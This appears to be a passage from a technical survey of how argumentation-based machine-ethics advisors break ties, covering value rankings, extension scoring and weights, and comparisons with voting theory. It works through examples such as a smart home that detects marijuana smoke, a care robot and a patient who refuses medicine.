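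Adding an attack from a to e lets a defend d against e, so without values there are two preferred extensions, {a, d, g} and {b, d, g}. This is a real tie, which the ranking breaks in favor of {a, d, g} if deontology ranks first and {b, d, g} if consequentialism does. A designer should therefore check the attacks before attributing a tie to the stakeholders' values or its removal to a ranking.

Argument e also attacks d, yet both are in {a, d, e, g} because the attack fails. When a one-way attack fails, the program may accept both arguments even though they conflict. The later Jiminy advisor avoids this with reverse defeats. Here, d would defeat e, which would also give {a, d, g}.

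### Comparing whole extensions

In their 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues leave the attacks alone. Their program computes the preferred extensions first and then selects those that serve the most important values. They illustrate this with the house that detects marijuana smoke, and label the arguments as follows:

| Argument | Conclusion | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A (parents) | Do not call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
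| B (law) | Call the police | Health, legality |
| C (manufacturer) | Do not call the police | Good treatment of consumers, privacy |
| D (child) | Medical use does not count as illegal | None |
| E (observation) | The use was recreational | None |

Each argument gets its values from the norms it uses. For example, the parents' norm that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour serves health, and their norm that the police should stay out once the parents know serves autonomy. Arguments D and E concern the state of the world, so they have no values.

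The preferred extensions are {B, E}, which leads to calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which does not. Each extension serves all the values of its arguments, so {B, E} serves legality and health, and {A, C, E} serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good treatment of consumers and health. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good treatment of consumers, health.

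A ranking of single values does not by itself rank sets of values, so Liao and colleagues consider two rules for ranking sets, both taken from Modgil and Prakken's work on preferences between arguments. Let V₁ and V₂ be the sets of values that two extensions serve, and let v′ ≥ v mean that v′ is at least as important as v.

- Elitist: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if there is some v in V₂ such that v′ ≥ v for every v′ in V₁.
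- Democratic: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if for every v in V₂ there is some v′ in V₁ such that v′ ≥ v.

These formulas become much simpler when the values have a total order. The elitist rule asks whether V₂ contains a value that is no higher than anything in V₁. If any value in V₂ meets this test, the lowest one does, so the rule compares the lowest value of each set. The democratic rule asks whether V₁ can match every value in V₂. It can do so exactly when its highest value matches the highest value in V₂, so this rule compares the highest values. (The names are misleading, since the democratic rule lets a single top value outweigh all the others.)

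In the smart home, the highest value of {B, E} is legality and the highest value of {A, C, E} is responsibility. Legality ranks higher, so the democratic rule selects {B, E} and the house calls the police. The lowest value of both extensions is health, so the elitist rule leaves them tied.

At least one best extension always exists, because there are finitely many extensions and both rules are transitive: if one set is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Repeatedly moving to a strictly better extension therefore never leads back to an earlier one and must eventually stop. But several extensions may be equally good, as in the smart home under the elitist rule, so the method does not guarantee a single recommendation even when the values have a strict total order.

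### How much depends on the labels

The elitist rule produces a tie because both the parents and the law associate their view of marijuana with health, which is the lowest value in each extension. If only the parents removed this label, the lowest value of {A, C, E} would be good treatment of consumers, which ranks above health, and the house would not call the police. If only the law removed it, the lowest value of {B, E} would be legality, and the house would call the police. A stakeholder can therefore gain under the elitist rule by leaving out an unimportant value.

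Under the democratic rule, a stakeholder can gain by adding an important value to its argument. The manufacturer has a norm that it should obey the law, which serves legality, but argument C does not use it. If it did, legality would be the highest value of both extensions, and the democratic rule would also leave a tie. The manufacturer could justify adding the norm because argument C already makes an exception for reports that the law requires.

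The choice of rule matters as much as the ranking. The six values can be put in a strict order in 720 ways, but under the democratic rule only the top value matters. If it is legality, the house calls the police. If it is health, there is a tie, because both extensions serve health. If it is any of the other four, the house does not call. Under the elitist rule, only the bottom value matters, and the extension that serves it loses, unless that value is health, which again produces a tie.

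| Rule | Orders that lead to calling the police | Orders that lead to not calling | Orders that leave a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 120 | 480 | 120 |
| Elitist | 480 | 120 | 120 |

{A, C, E} serves more values than {B, E}, so it is more likely to include both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked value. This helps it under the democratic rule and harms it under the elitist one. Liao and colleagues use both rules in the example and recommend neither. Neither rule counts the values an extension serves or measures how much more important one value is than another. Measuring differences in importance would require numerical weights.

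### The same ranking, used earlier or later

These rules could also cancel attacks by comparing the values of two arguments that attack each other. Under the democratic rule, the law's argument outranks both arguments that attack it, so their attacks fail and {B, E} is the only preferred extension. The house calls the police, as it did when the program compared whole extensions.

The elitist rule gives a different result. The lowest-ranked value of the manufacturer's argument is good treatment of consumers, which ranks above health, the lowest-ranked value of the law's argument. The manufacturer's attack on the law's argument therefore succeeds, and the law's attack on the manufacturer's argument fails. The only preferred extension is {A, C, E}, so the house does not call the police. The same ranking and rule left a tie when the program compared whole extensions, because {A, C, E} also contains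 the parents' argument, which adds health to that extension's values.

Comparing whole extensions has another weakness when they disagree about facts. In the earlier example, John does not know whether there will be a rail strike. If the arguments for taking the train, the car and the bus all attack one another, there are five preferred extensions. If John can also work on the train and ranks finishing his paper above everything else, only {no strike, train} serves this value. The democratic rule therefore selects that extension, which is the wishful thinking that Prakken wanted to exclude.

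Bench-Capon's method avoids this mistake because no value can cancel an attack by a factual argument. The dispute about the strike stays open, and the program may still have several extensions. A designer who prefers to compare whole extensions could compare only those that contain the same factual arguments. This would not settle the dispute either, but John would at least know that he still has to find out about the strike.

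### Who ranks the values?

Liao and colleagues (2019) assume that the advisor already has a ranking. They expect certification authorities to provide the relevant values and priorities when they approve a system for sale. They argue that this is feasible because designers know in advance what a system can do, how autonomous it is and how critical its task is. An aircraft autopilot is critical, whereas a malfunctioning smart home could not kill hundreds of people. Users of a non-critical system could be free to set the ranking themselves.

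On this view, the parents could probably rank the values for their own house. Under the democratic rule, if they put responsibility or autonomy first, the house would not call the police about the marijuana. Their child, who lives there too, might choose a different order. The number of possible deaths also seems too narrow a test of how critical a system is, since a call to the police could give a teenager a criminal record.

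Liao and colleagues list the ranking of values as an open challenge. They suggest that another layer of argumentation may be needed to decide which values take priority, since stakeholders' arguments may conflict because their values do. But that layer would produce its own graph, which could also have several extensions. They also worry that it may be unfair for stakeholders to submit their norms one after another, because the last can take the others' norms into account. The labels increase this advantage, since a stakeholder who knows the ranking and the rule can see which value to add or leave out.

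By 2023 Liao and colleagues had changed their approach. In their paper on the Jiminy advisor, they reject a built-in global order of stakeholders, purposes or values because "no agreement may exist on such an ordering". They compare the stakeholders to sovereign countries, which international law does not rank. They do not use value-based reasoning, and the advisor ranks stakeholders according to the situation instead of ranking values.

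In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), each audience has its own linear order of the values, and each order produces its own graph of defeats. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, so identifying these arguments requires no common ranking. This could settle whether Hal must compensate Carla, but not whether to alert the parents or the police, because the argument for each option loses under one of the orders.

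Stakeholders may also need to agree on only part of a ranking. Bench-Capon points out that people can accept some of the same arguments while disagreeing about the order of some values. In the smart home, the democratic rule depends only on the top value, so if everyone puts privacy first, the house does not call the police, even if they disagree about the other five values. Agreement on the lower values would not help if the law puts legality first and the parents put autonomy first.

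## Scoring extensions and actions with numbers

A ranking of values shows which of two values matters more, but not how much more. A program can instead give each extension or action a numerical score and recommend the one with the best score. Some scores come from the graph alone, such as a count of attacks. Others come from outside it, such as an estimate of how much danger a patient is in.

### Counting spare attacks

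*On Supported Inference and Extension Selection in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic, 2015) gives rules for choosing among extensions using only the arguments and their attacks. One rule compares two extensions by scoring each on the largest number of its attacks on the other that it could lose and still be an extension.

They illustrate the rule with a graph of four arguments. Suppose A and B support alerting the parents, and C and D support alerting the police. The attacks are as follows:

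- A attacks C and D.
- B attacks C.
- C attacks A.
- D attacks B.

The preferred extensions are {A, B} and {C, D}. Both A and B attack C, so {A, B} could lose one of these two attacks and still defend itself. {C, D} could not lose any of its attacks, because only C attacks A and only D attacks B. {A, B} therefore wins one to zero, and the house alerts the parents. With more than two extensions, the program compares every pair and selects the extension with the highest number of wins minus losses.

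Another of their rules counts the arguments in each extension that the other extension does not attack. Both counts are zero here, so the rule gives a tie. Whether the graph contains a reason to prefer the parents therefore depends on which rule the designer chose.

A spare attack is also doubtful as a moral reason. Two independent objections to calling the police may well be stronger than one, but the graph does not record whether objections are independent. Suppose the arguments for the parents and the police attack each other, and the parents submit theirs twice. Each copy attacks the police argument, so one of these attacks is spare. The police argument has no spare attack because it needs one against each copy, so the parents break the tie by repeating their argument.

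Arguments about a different question can also break a tie. Suppose the house must also decide whether to keep a recording. The argument for calling the parents attacks the argument for keeping it, because family matters should stay private. The argument for calling the police attacks the argument for deleting it, because the police need evidence. The argument for keeping the recording attacks the argument for deleting it, but not the reverse. The extensions are {parents, delete} and {police, keep}. The second has one extra attack because both its members attack deletion, so the house calls the police. The arguments about the recording therefore determine whom the house calls, even though neither attacks the argument for the parents or the police. Konieczny and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that their selection lacks directionality, the property that an argument is affected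 only by arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain of attacks.

### Counting how often an argument appears

Konieczny and colleagues also propose scoring each argument by the number of extensions that contain it. One way to score an extension is to add up its arguments' scores.

This gives a strange result for John, who does not know whether there will be a rail strike. When the train, the car and the bus are equally good, he has five preferred extensions. "No strike" belongs to three of them and "strike" to only two, because the train is available only without a strike. The car and the bus each belong to two, and the train to one. So {no strike, car} and {no strike, bus} each score 3 + 2 = 5, while the other three score 4. John concludes that there will be no strike only because he would have more ways to travel if there were none. He still has to choose between the car and the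 bus.

The paper gives an example with eight arguments and five extensions, where the sums are 12, 12, 12, 11 and 9, so three extensions tie. Konieczny and colleagues offer another method that gives a single set in this case. It goes through the arguments from the most to the least common and adds each one that does not conflict with those already chosen. But the resulting set is not an extension, because one of its members has an attacker that nothing in the set attacks.

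### Ranking sets of arguments

Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, in *Ranking Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2021), rank every set of arguments by how close it is to being acceptable. They extend the method in *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2026). If outside constraints rule out all the extensions, a program can use such a ranking to select the best of the remaining sets.

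It is less useful for breaking ties. Skiba and colleagues reason that all the extensions a definition allows should share first place, because the definition does not distinguish between them. Their ranking for preferred extensions therefore leaves all preferred extensions tied.

Their ranking for semi-stable extensions can separate some of them. (A semi-stable extension is a complete extension that leaves as few arguments as possible neither accepted nor attacked.) The ranking compares two sets by four lists, and moves to the next list only if the sets are equal on the previous one:

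1. The attacks between the set's own members.
2. The members that the set does not defend.
3. The outside arguments that the set defends and could add without conflict.
4. The outside arguments that the set does not attack.

A set ranks higher if its list is a proper part of the other set's list. In the graph with A, B, C and D, each extension attacks both arguments outside it, so both extensions have four empty lists and remain tied.

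The ranking does break a tie in another graph. Suppose the arguments for calling the parents and for calling the police attack each other, and the police argument also attacks a third argument that attacks itself, such as a sensor's report that all its reports are false. {police} then attacks every argument outside it, while {parents} does not attack the third argument. {police} therefore ranks higher, and the house calls the police because of an argument that could never be accepted.

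| Graph | Spare attacks | Semi-stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and police attack each other | Tie | Tie |
| The four arguments A, B, C and D | Parents | Tie |
| The parents submit their argument twice | Parents | Tie |
| The house must also decide about a recording | Police | Tie |
| The police argument also attacks a self-attacking argument | Tie | Police |

Neither method breaks the tie in the first graph, which is symmetrical. When they do break a tie, they do so because of a detail of the attacks that has no clear moral importance.

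Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Skiba and colleagues show this for the rule that counts unattacked arguments, using three arguments that each attack the next in a ring. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Under CF2, the definition that allows each of the three as an extension, each has one win and one loss, so they remain tied.

### Weights for a patient who refuses medicine

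Weights from outside the graph can carry information about what is at stake. In *Selecting Extensions in Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues use weights on attacks to select among extensions when there are too many. Earlier work had used such weights to ignore weak attacks when there were too few extensions.

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) apply weights to a moral dilemma. A care robot brings a patient medicine that would very likely help, but the patient refuses it. Beneficence, the principle of promoting the patient's well-being, supports giving the medicine, while respect for autonomy supports not giving it.

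In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a derivation that starts from facts and assumptions, and other arguments can attack only its assumptions. Here the two ethical principles are the assumptions. Baldi and colleagues put weights on the facts because they want to avoid weighting the principles in advance. On a scale from 0 to 10, the risk of physical harm without the medicine has weight 7, and the patient's refusal has weight 9.

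A derivation takes the lowest weight among the facts it uses. The principles count as infinitely heavy, so they never lower the result.

| Derivation | What it uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | Risk (7), beneficence | 7 |
| Do not give the medicine | Refusal (9), autonomy | 9 |
| Attack on autonomy | Giving the medicine (7), refusal (9) | 7 |
| Attack on beneficence | Not giving the medicine (9), risk (7) | 7 |

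Without further rules, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. The user can also set a budget for inconsistency, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a chosen weight. If it ignores several attacks, only the heaviest counts against the budget. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore both attacks, which adds a third extension containing both principles. This extension supports both giving and not giving the medicine, so it does not help the robot choose.

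Baldi and colleagues therefore compare the weights of the actions. Not giving the medicine has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so they describe not giving it as "slightly" recommended. A human operator can override the recommendation. Baldi and colleagues want the system to lay out the conflict and leave the decision to a person.

The weights of the attacks could not have broken this tie, because each attack depends on both the risk and the refusal and so always has the lower of their two weights. The recommendation depends only on which of the two inputs is higher. The robot should give the medicine if the risk is higher and should not if the refusal is higher. If both are 9, all four derivations have weight 9 and the tie remains.

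### Combining several reasons for one action

The patient example has one reason for each action, but actions often have several effects. In *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments* (2006), Bench-Capon and Prakken combine all the reasons for an action into one argument and all the reasons against it into another, a step called accrual. They add a rule that prevents any smaller group of those reasons from counting separately, then compare the combined arguments by the values each action promotes and demotes.

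In their example, a judge has to punish an offender and can choose between prison, a fine and community service. The judge also wants to deter others, rehabilitate the offender and protect the public.

| Sentence | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Punishment, deterrence, protection | Rehabilitation |
| Fine | Punishment, deterrence | Nothing |
| Community service | Punishment, rehabilitation | Deterrence |

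The question is how best to punish, so punishment outweighs any combination of other values. The arguments for prison and community service therefore defeat the arguments against them. If rehabilitation also matters more than deterrence and protection together, community service defeats prison.

The judge still has to compare community service with the fine. Community service rehabilitates the offender but weakens deterrence, while the fine only adds deterrence. If the judge has no preference, there are two preferred extensions, and Bench-Capon and Prakken leave the choice to be made outside the system.

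The original example uses orderings rather than numbers. Suppose instead that deterrence is worth 2 points, protection 1 and rehabilitation 4, and that the judge adds the values a sentence promotes and subtracts those it demotes. Prison then scores −1, while the fine and community service both score 2. Community service wins if rehabilitation is worth 4.1, and the fine wins if it is worth 3.9. In all three cases rehabilitation is worth more than deterrence and protection together, as in the original example. Points therefore break the tie only by adding a precise ratio between rehabilitation and deterrence, and few judges could justify that level of precision.

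Scores alone would not remove another limit of combining reasons. The method finds the best way to achieve one goal, so it treats the sentences as alternatives. If the judge could impose both a fine and community service, the fine might still be worth adding for its deterrent effect, but the argument for it has already been defeated. Bench-Capon and Prakken leave this problem to future work.

### Scoring plans by what one might regret

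An action may also have uncertain results, and people may judge those results by different moral theories. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* by scoring policies, which are plans that specify what to do in each situation and at each time.

One method builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision by imagining how one would look back on it from each possible outcome. Every outcome of a policy yields an argument that the policy was right. An argument for another policy attacks it if, according to some moral theory, the other outcome is better and the other policy could also be expected to do better from the start. The attack fails if the policy under attack is preferable under a higher-ranked theory. The program calculates a policy's non-acceptability by multiplying the probability of each outcome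 by the number of attacks on its argument and adding up the results. It then chooses the policy with the lowest score.

Kolker and colleagues test this on the case of Hal, who needs insulin and could take some from Carla. In a small, two-hour version, each death counts as −10. If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.84, for an expected value of −8.4. If he takes the insulin at once, both live with probability 0.6, one dies with probability 0.3 and both die with probability 0.1, for an expected value of −5. Suppose these are the only two policies and the only theory adds up the harm to both people. The outcome in which both live then attacks the outcomes in which Hal waits and dies, so waiting scores 0.84, while taking the insulin scores 0. Even if Hal takes the insulin and both people die, he has no reason to regret the decision, because waiting had a lower expected value.

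The full experiment covers the 200 minutes until Hal's next delivery, in ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step and Carla a 0.1 chance. If Hal sets out for Carla's house, there is a 0.2 chance that the police arrest him and he has to wait. While searching the house, he can leave a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of paying for the insulin, or a small one, which has a 0.1 chance.

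One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. A third forbids stealing, and a fourth allows it with compensation. The planner first discards every policy for which another policy does at least as well under every theory and better under at least one. It then scores the rest.

| Moral theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Takes the insulin | 0.109 |
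| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Takes the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Waits at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and no stealing, all equal | Takes the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and compensation equal, Carla's welfare below them | Takes the insulin and leaves the large sum | 0.147 |

The result can be bad even when the score is 0. When Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to survive twenty steps with a 0.4 chance at each, so he is almost certain to die. The score is 0 because any risk to Carla blocks the objections made on Hal's behalf.

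Scores from different rows are also hard to compare. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability "somewhat recovered" when they added the compensation theory, since it was 0.147 rather than 0.237. But the row scoring 0.147 also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's. The closest comparison is the row with the same ranking and no compensation theory, where the score was 0, so adding the theory raised the score.

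When the method included only the theories about Hal's and Carla's welfare, the policies of leaving a large sum and leaving a small sum had exactly the same non-acceptability. The money does not matter under either theory, so more precise probabilities would not have broken the tie. Adding the compensation theory broke it, and Hal then left the large sum.

Another version of the planner includes practical goals and a budget. In the experiment, when several policies share the lowest score, this version chooses the one with the fewest steps. If a designer counted money instead of steps, the same rule would make Hal leave the small sum, unless that conflicted with a moral theory.

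### Changing one weight

Numbers make exact ties rarer, but the advice may then depend on a difference that nobody can justify. In the patient dilemma, for example, Baldi and colleagues describe a patient whose physical condition rates 0.9 for severity and whose mental capacity is reduced, at 0.8. For their weighted example, they assume that this gives a risk of 0.7, but earlier in the same paper they report that an existing risk-assessment system rated a patient with the same two values at 95%.

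| Weight of the risk | Weight of the refusal | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Do not give the medicine |
| 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 9.5 | 9 | Give the medicine |

The patient, the principles and the attacks are the same in every row. Even rounding can change the result, because the published program works with whole numbers. On a ten-point scale, rounding 9.5 down to 9 gives a tie, while rounding it up to 10 favours the medicine. On a hundred-point scale, the medicine wins by 95 to 90.

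The comparison also assumes that a risk of 7 matters as much as a refusal of 7. One score measures a danger to health and the other how strongly a person objects, and nothing in the case establishes how to convert between them. Although Baldi and colleagues put no weights on the principles, whoever sets the two scales in effect decides how much beneficence counts against autonomy. In this system, the reduced mental capacity raises the risk score but leaves the refusal at 9. A doctor might reasonably think that reduced capacity should also lower the refusal score. If that score were 6, the robot would recommend the medicine even with the original risk of 7.

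A designer could treat scores that differ by less than some margin as tied, but would then have to justify the margin. It seems better to vary each weight across the range of plausible estimates and check whether the advice changes. For this patient, estimates of 7 and 9.5 lead to opposite advice, so the robot should tell its operator that the case is undecided.

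## Why voting rules produce ties too, and how they break them

Stakeholders who cannot agree on arguments, values or weights could vote on what the machine should do. Liao and colleagues doubt that this would help, since they describe ties as a disadvantage that argumentation shares with social choice. Voting theorists have worked out exactly when a fair rule must leave a tie, which lets us test this comparison. It holds only in part, because votes and argumentation graphs can tie for the same reason but do not always tie in the same cases.

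### Two voters and two options

A voting rule takes a ballot from each voter, usually a ranking of the options, and returns one or more winners. A resolute rule always returns exactly one winner. A rule is anonymous if swapping ballots between voters never changes the result, and neutral if renaming the options on every ballot renames the winners in the same way.

Suppose a smart home asks its user and the law whether to alert the parents or the police. The user votes for the parents and the law votes for the police. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, shows in a few lines that no rule can be resolute, anonymous and neutral here:

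1. Assume that the rule chooses the parents.
2. Swap the two options on both ballots, so that the user votes for the police and the law for the parents. By neutrality, the rule must now choose the police.
3. There is still one vote for each option, so by anonymity the rule must still choose the parents.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, and assuming that the rule chooses the police leads to the same contradiction. A designer therefore has to give up at least one of the three properties.

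### Moulin's condition

With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule has all three properties. In 1983 Hervé Moulin gave the condition for any number of voters and options. As Ozkes and Sanver (2020) state it in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, a resolute, anonymous and neutral rule for *n* voters and *m* options exists if and only if *m* is not a sum of divisors of *n* that are greater than 1. The sum may use the same divisor more than once.

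An example with six voters and five options shows why such a sum forces a tie. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and 2 + 3 = 5, so we split the options into a group of two and a group of three. The first voter can have any ranking. Each later voter's ballot is the previous one with every option replaced by the next in its group, and the last in each group replaced by the first. Because 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3, the same replacement turns the sixth ballot back into the first. Renaming every option in this way therefore turns each voter's ballot into the next voter's and leaves the same six ballots overall. Whichever option a rule chose, neutrality would require it to choose a different one from the same ballots.

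*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* proves the other direction by sorting the options in the same way. Two options belong to the same group if some renaming turns one into the other and leaves the ballots as a whole unchanged. The size of each group always divides *n*. If *m* is not a sum of divisors greater than 1, at least one group has a single member, and a rule can choose that option without breaking either symmetry. (*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) presents this as a side result.)

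The option that remains may be the one every voter ranks last. With two voters and three options, Moulin's condition allows a rule, because 3 is not a sum of 2s. Suppose one voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the same two ballots, so the rule must choose *c*.

Most people would also want a rule to be efficient, which means that it never chooses an option when there is another that every voter prefers. This makes the condition stricter, because *n* must then have no prime divisor less than or equal to *m*.

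| Voters | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule | Only inefficient rules | No rule |
| 3 | Efficient rule | No rule | Only inefficient rules |
| 4 | No rule | Only inefficient rules | No rule |
| 5 | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | Efficient rule |
| 6 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 7 | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | Efficient rule |

A designer who can choose the number of stakeholders should therefore prefer five to four or six. The choice of rule still matters. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, point out that several classical rules guarantee a single winner only when there are two options and an odd number of voters. One is the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it.

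### The same symmetry in a graph

An argumentation graph has no voters, but renaming its arguments corresponds to renaming the options in a vote. Let *G* be the graph in which the arguments *A* and *B* attack each other, and let *f* be a rule that uses only the attacks to select exactly one set of accepted arguments for every graph. Let π be the swap of *A* and *B*.

1. Because *f* looks only at the attacks, renaming the arguments renames the result: *f*(π(*G*)) = π(*f*(*G*)).
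2. Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the attacks as they were: π(*G*) = *G*.
3. Therefore *f*(*G*) = π(*f*(*G*)), so the accepted set stays the same when *A* and *B* swap places.

Swapping *A* and *B* turns {*A*} into {*B*}, so *f* can't return either one. That leaves ∅ and {*A*, *B*}, but the members of {*A*, *B*} attack each other. The only acceptable answer is therefore ∅, which is also the grounded extension.

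The same argument works for larger graphs. If four witnesses form a ring and each discredits the next, moving every witness one place along leaves the attacks unchanged, so a single answer must again accept nobody.

Unlike the voting proof, this derivation does not end in a contradiction, because a rule for graphs is allowed to accept no arguments. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) defines the ideal extension as the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. Like the grounded extension, it is always unique, but it can be larger. If *A* and *B* attack each other and *B* also attacks itself, the grounded extension is empty but the ideal extension is {*A*}. Without the self-attack, both are empty.

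A committee can get a similar result by agreeing that a tied motion fails. "No decision" then becomes a third option with a special status, while the other two remain equal. Bubboloni and Gori study such rules, which are neutral within classes of options but may favour one class over another. This is often fine for a committee that can meet again next week. But a machine that accepts no argument still does something, so the impossibility applies again as soon as the designer requires an action.

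Social choice theorists compare voting rules by the axioms they satisfy, and researchers in argumentation have adopted much the same method. Van der Torre and Vesic's *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* classifies fifteen definitions of an extension by which of twenty-seven principles they satisfy.

### Two against one

Many ties in a graph do not come from symmetry. In the smart home that detects marijuana smoke, the parents and the manufacturer oppose calling the police, while the law supports it. A majority vote would go two to one against the call, but the graph has two preferred extensions, one for each side.

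Adding more opponents would not break the tie. If a hundred other manufacturers repeat the same argument, the graph can record it as a single node. If each brings a new argument against the call, the new arguments join the parents' extension, but the law's argument attacks them all in return, so its extension also remains.

The law's argument has two opponents and each of the others has one, so the positions in this graph are not interchangeable. A rule could use that difference to choose, but the preferred definition does not.

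In this case, Liao and colleagues' comparison with social choice makes argumentation look better than it should. Three voters who each choose one of two actions cannot tie under majority rule, while three stakeholders in an argumentation graph easily can. But voting ignores reasons, such as the observation that countered the child's argument about medical use. It also gives power to whoever draws up the list of voters. If the law had two votes, one for the police and one for the prosecutor, the result would be a two-two tie.

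With three actions, a vote can tie as well. At the first level of the smart-speaker example, the law, the user and the manufacturer each favour a different action, so each action gets one vote under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. Second choices could break the tie. If the user and the manufacturer both ranked complying with the law second, that action would beat each of the others by two votes to one. But the stakeholders' norms contain obligations rather than rankings, so the designer would have to ask for the rankings separately.

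### Majority cycles and attack cycles

Rankings can produce a tie of their own. Suppose a house can alert the parents, alert the police or do nothing, and three stakeholders rank these actions:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Alert the parents | Do nothing | Alert the police |
| Manufacturer | Do nothing | Alert the police | Alert the parents |
| Law | Alert the police | Alert the parents | Do nothing |

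Two of the three prefer alerting the parents to doing nothing, two prefer doing nothing to alerting the police, and two prefer alerting the police to alerting the parents. The majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) uses a profile of this shape as the standard example of a tie that nobody can break fairly. Replacing each action with the next one in the cycle gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Any anonymous and neutral rule must therefore treat all three actions as tied.

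The same cycle gives a different result in an argument graph. The house can take only one of the three actions, so the arguments for them all attack one another, and there are three preferred extensions, one for each action. If the designer uses the majority's preferences as priorities, an attack fails when a majority prefers its target to the attacker. Each argument then defeats one rival and is defeated by the other. This is the ring of three, whose only preferred extension is empty, so the preferences that were supposed to break the tie leave the house with no recommendation instead of three.

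CF2 and the stage definition would both bring back the three-way tie. Christof Spanring explains in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) that a stage extension is a conflict-free set that, together with the arguments it attacks, covers as much of the graph as possible. In the ring, each single argument covers itself and the one it attacks. No conflict-free set covers all three, so each argument alone is a stage extension.

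Cycles of even length do not restore the match. When four voters' rankings rotate in the same way, each option beats the next by three votes to one, forming a ring, and opposite options tie at two votes each. By symmetry, a vote leaves all four options tied. The ring of four attacks, however, has two preferred extensions, each containing two opposite options. If only one option can be chosen, opposite options must also attack each other, and the only preferred extension is again the empty set.

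Such cycles seem to be rare in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by a majority, in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. Only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting site had one. In some of the other polls, two options split the voters evenly, so not all of them contain cycles. A moral advisor with a handful of stakeholders probably resembles the online polls more than the public elections.

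### How often votes tie

If *n* voters each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, and *n* is even, the probability of a tie is the number of ways to pick half of the voters, divided by 2ⁿ. This is 50% for two voters, 24.6% for ten and 8.0% for a hundred. For large *n* the probability is roughly 0.8/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of voters halves it.

With three voters and three options, a plurality tie occurs when all three voters choose differently. This happens in 6 of the 27 possible combinations of votes, or about 22%. Adding voters does not always make ties less likely. With five voters and three options, two options tie with two votes each in 90 of 243 combinations, or about 37%.

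Stakeholders do not vote by tossing coins. The figures probably understate the problem of ties for a moral advisor, because the advisor matters most when stakeholders disagree, and two voters who choose differently between two options always tie.

*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) extends the calculation to many voting rules and to voters whose opinions are related. For most common rules, the probability of a tie among *n* random votes is either zero or falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. Three-way ties are rarer, and for rules such as plurality and Borda their probability falls in proportion to 1/*n*.

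Lawmakers sometimes overlook ties among more than two candidates. Xia quotes a 2019 provision of the Alabama Code under which the sheriff decides a tie "between the two highest candidates" by lot, with no rule for a three-way tie. The smart speaker's three-way tie shows that the designer of a moral advisor should plan for larger ties too.

Ties generally become rarer as more people vote, but under Copeland's rule they stay about equally common when votes are random. The rule counts how many other options each option beats by a majority. It doesn't count the size of each majority, so changing a few ballots rarely breaks a tie. A graph of attacks has the same limitation because it shows which arguments attack which others, but not how strongly.

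Xia also counted ties in 307 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data:

| Rule | The winner has | Tied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | The most points for high places | 1.6% |
| Copeland | The most majority wins over other options | 2.6% |
| Plurality | The most first places | 4.6% |
| Single transferable vote | Survived repeated removal of the option with the fewest first places | 7.5% |
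| Veto | The fewest last places | 31.3% |

Not all of these data come from real elections, and Xia warns against generalising from them. Copeland's rule ties much less often on these data than with random votes, probably because real opinions are less evenly balanced. The veto rule does badly mainly when there are more options than voters, which guarantees a tie. If three stakeholders each veto one of ten actions, at least seven actions have no veto. An advisor that lets each stakeholder block its least acceptable action would often produce such ties.

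### Giving up a symmetry

No tie-breaking method preserves anonymity, neutrality and a single outcome in every case. Four common methods differ in what they sacrifice, and each has a counterpart in argumentation.

| Method | Anonymous | Neutral | Always one outcome | Counterpart in argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of options | Yes | No | Yes | A default action or a fixed ranking of arguments |
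| Casting vote | No | Yes | Yes | A ranking of stakeholders |
| Second rule | Yes | Yes | No | A further comparison of the extensions' attacks |
| Parallel universes | Yes | Yes | No | Keeping every preferred extension |

The table assumes that the original rule and any second rule are anonymous and neutral. A lottery could also be anonymous and neutral, but it would treat the options alike only in their chances of being chosen, not in the outcome.

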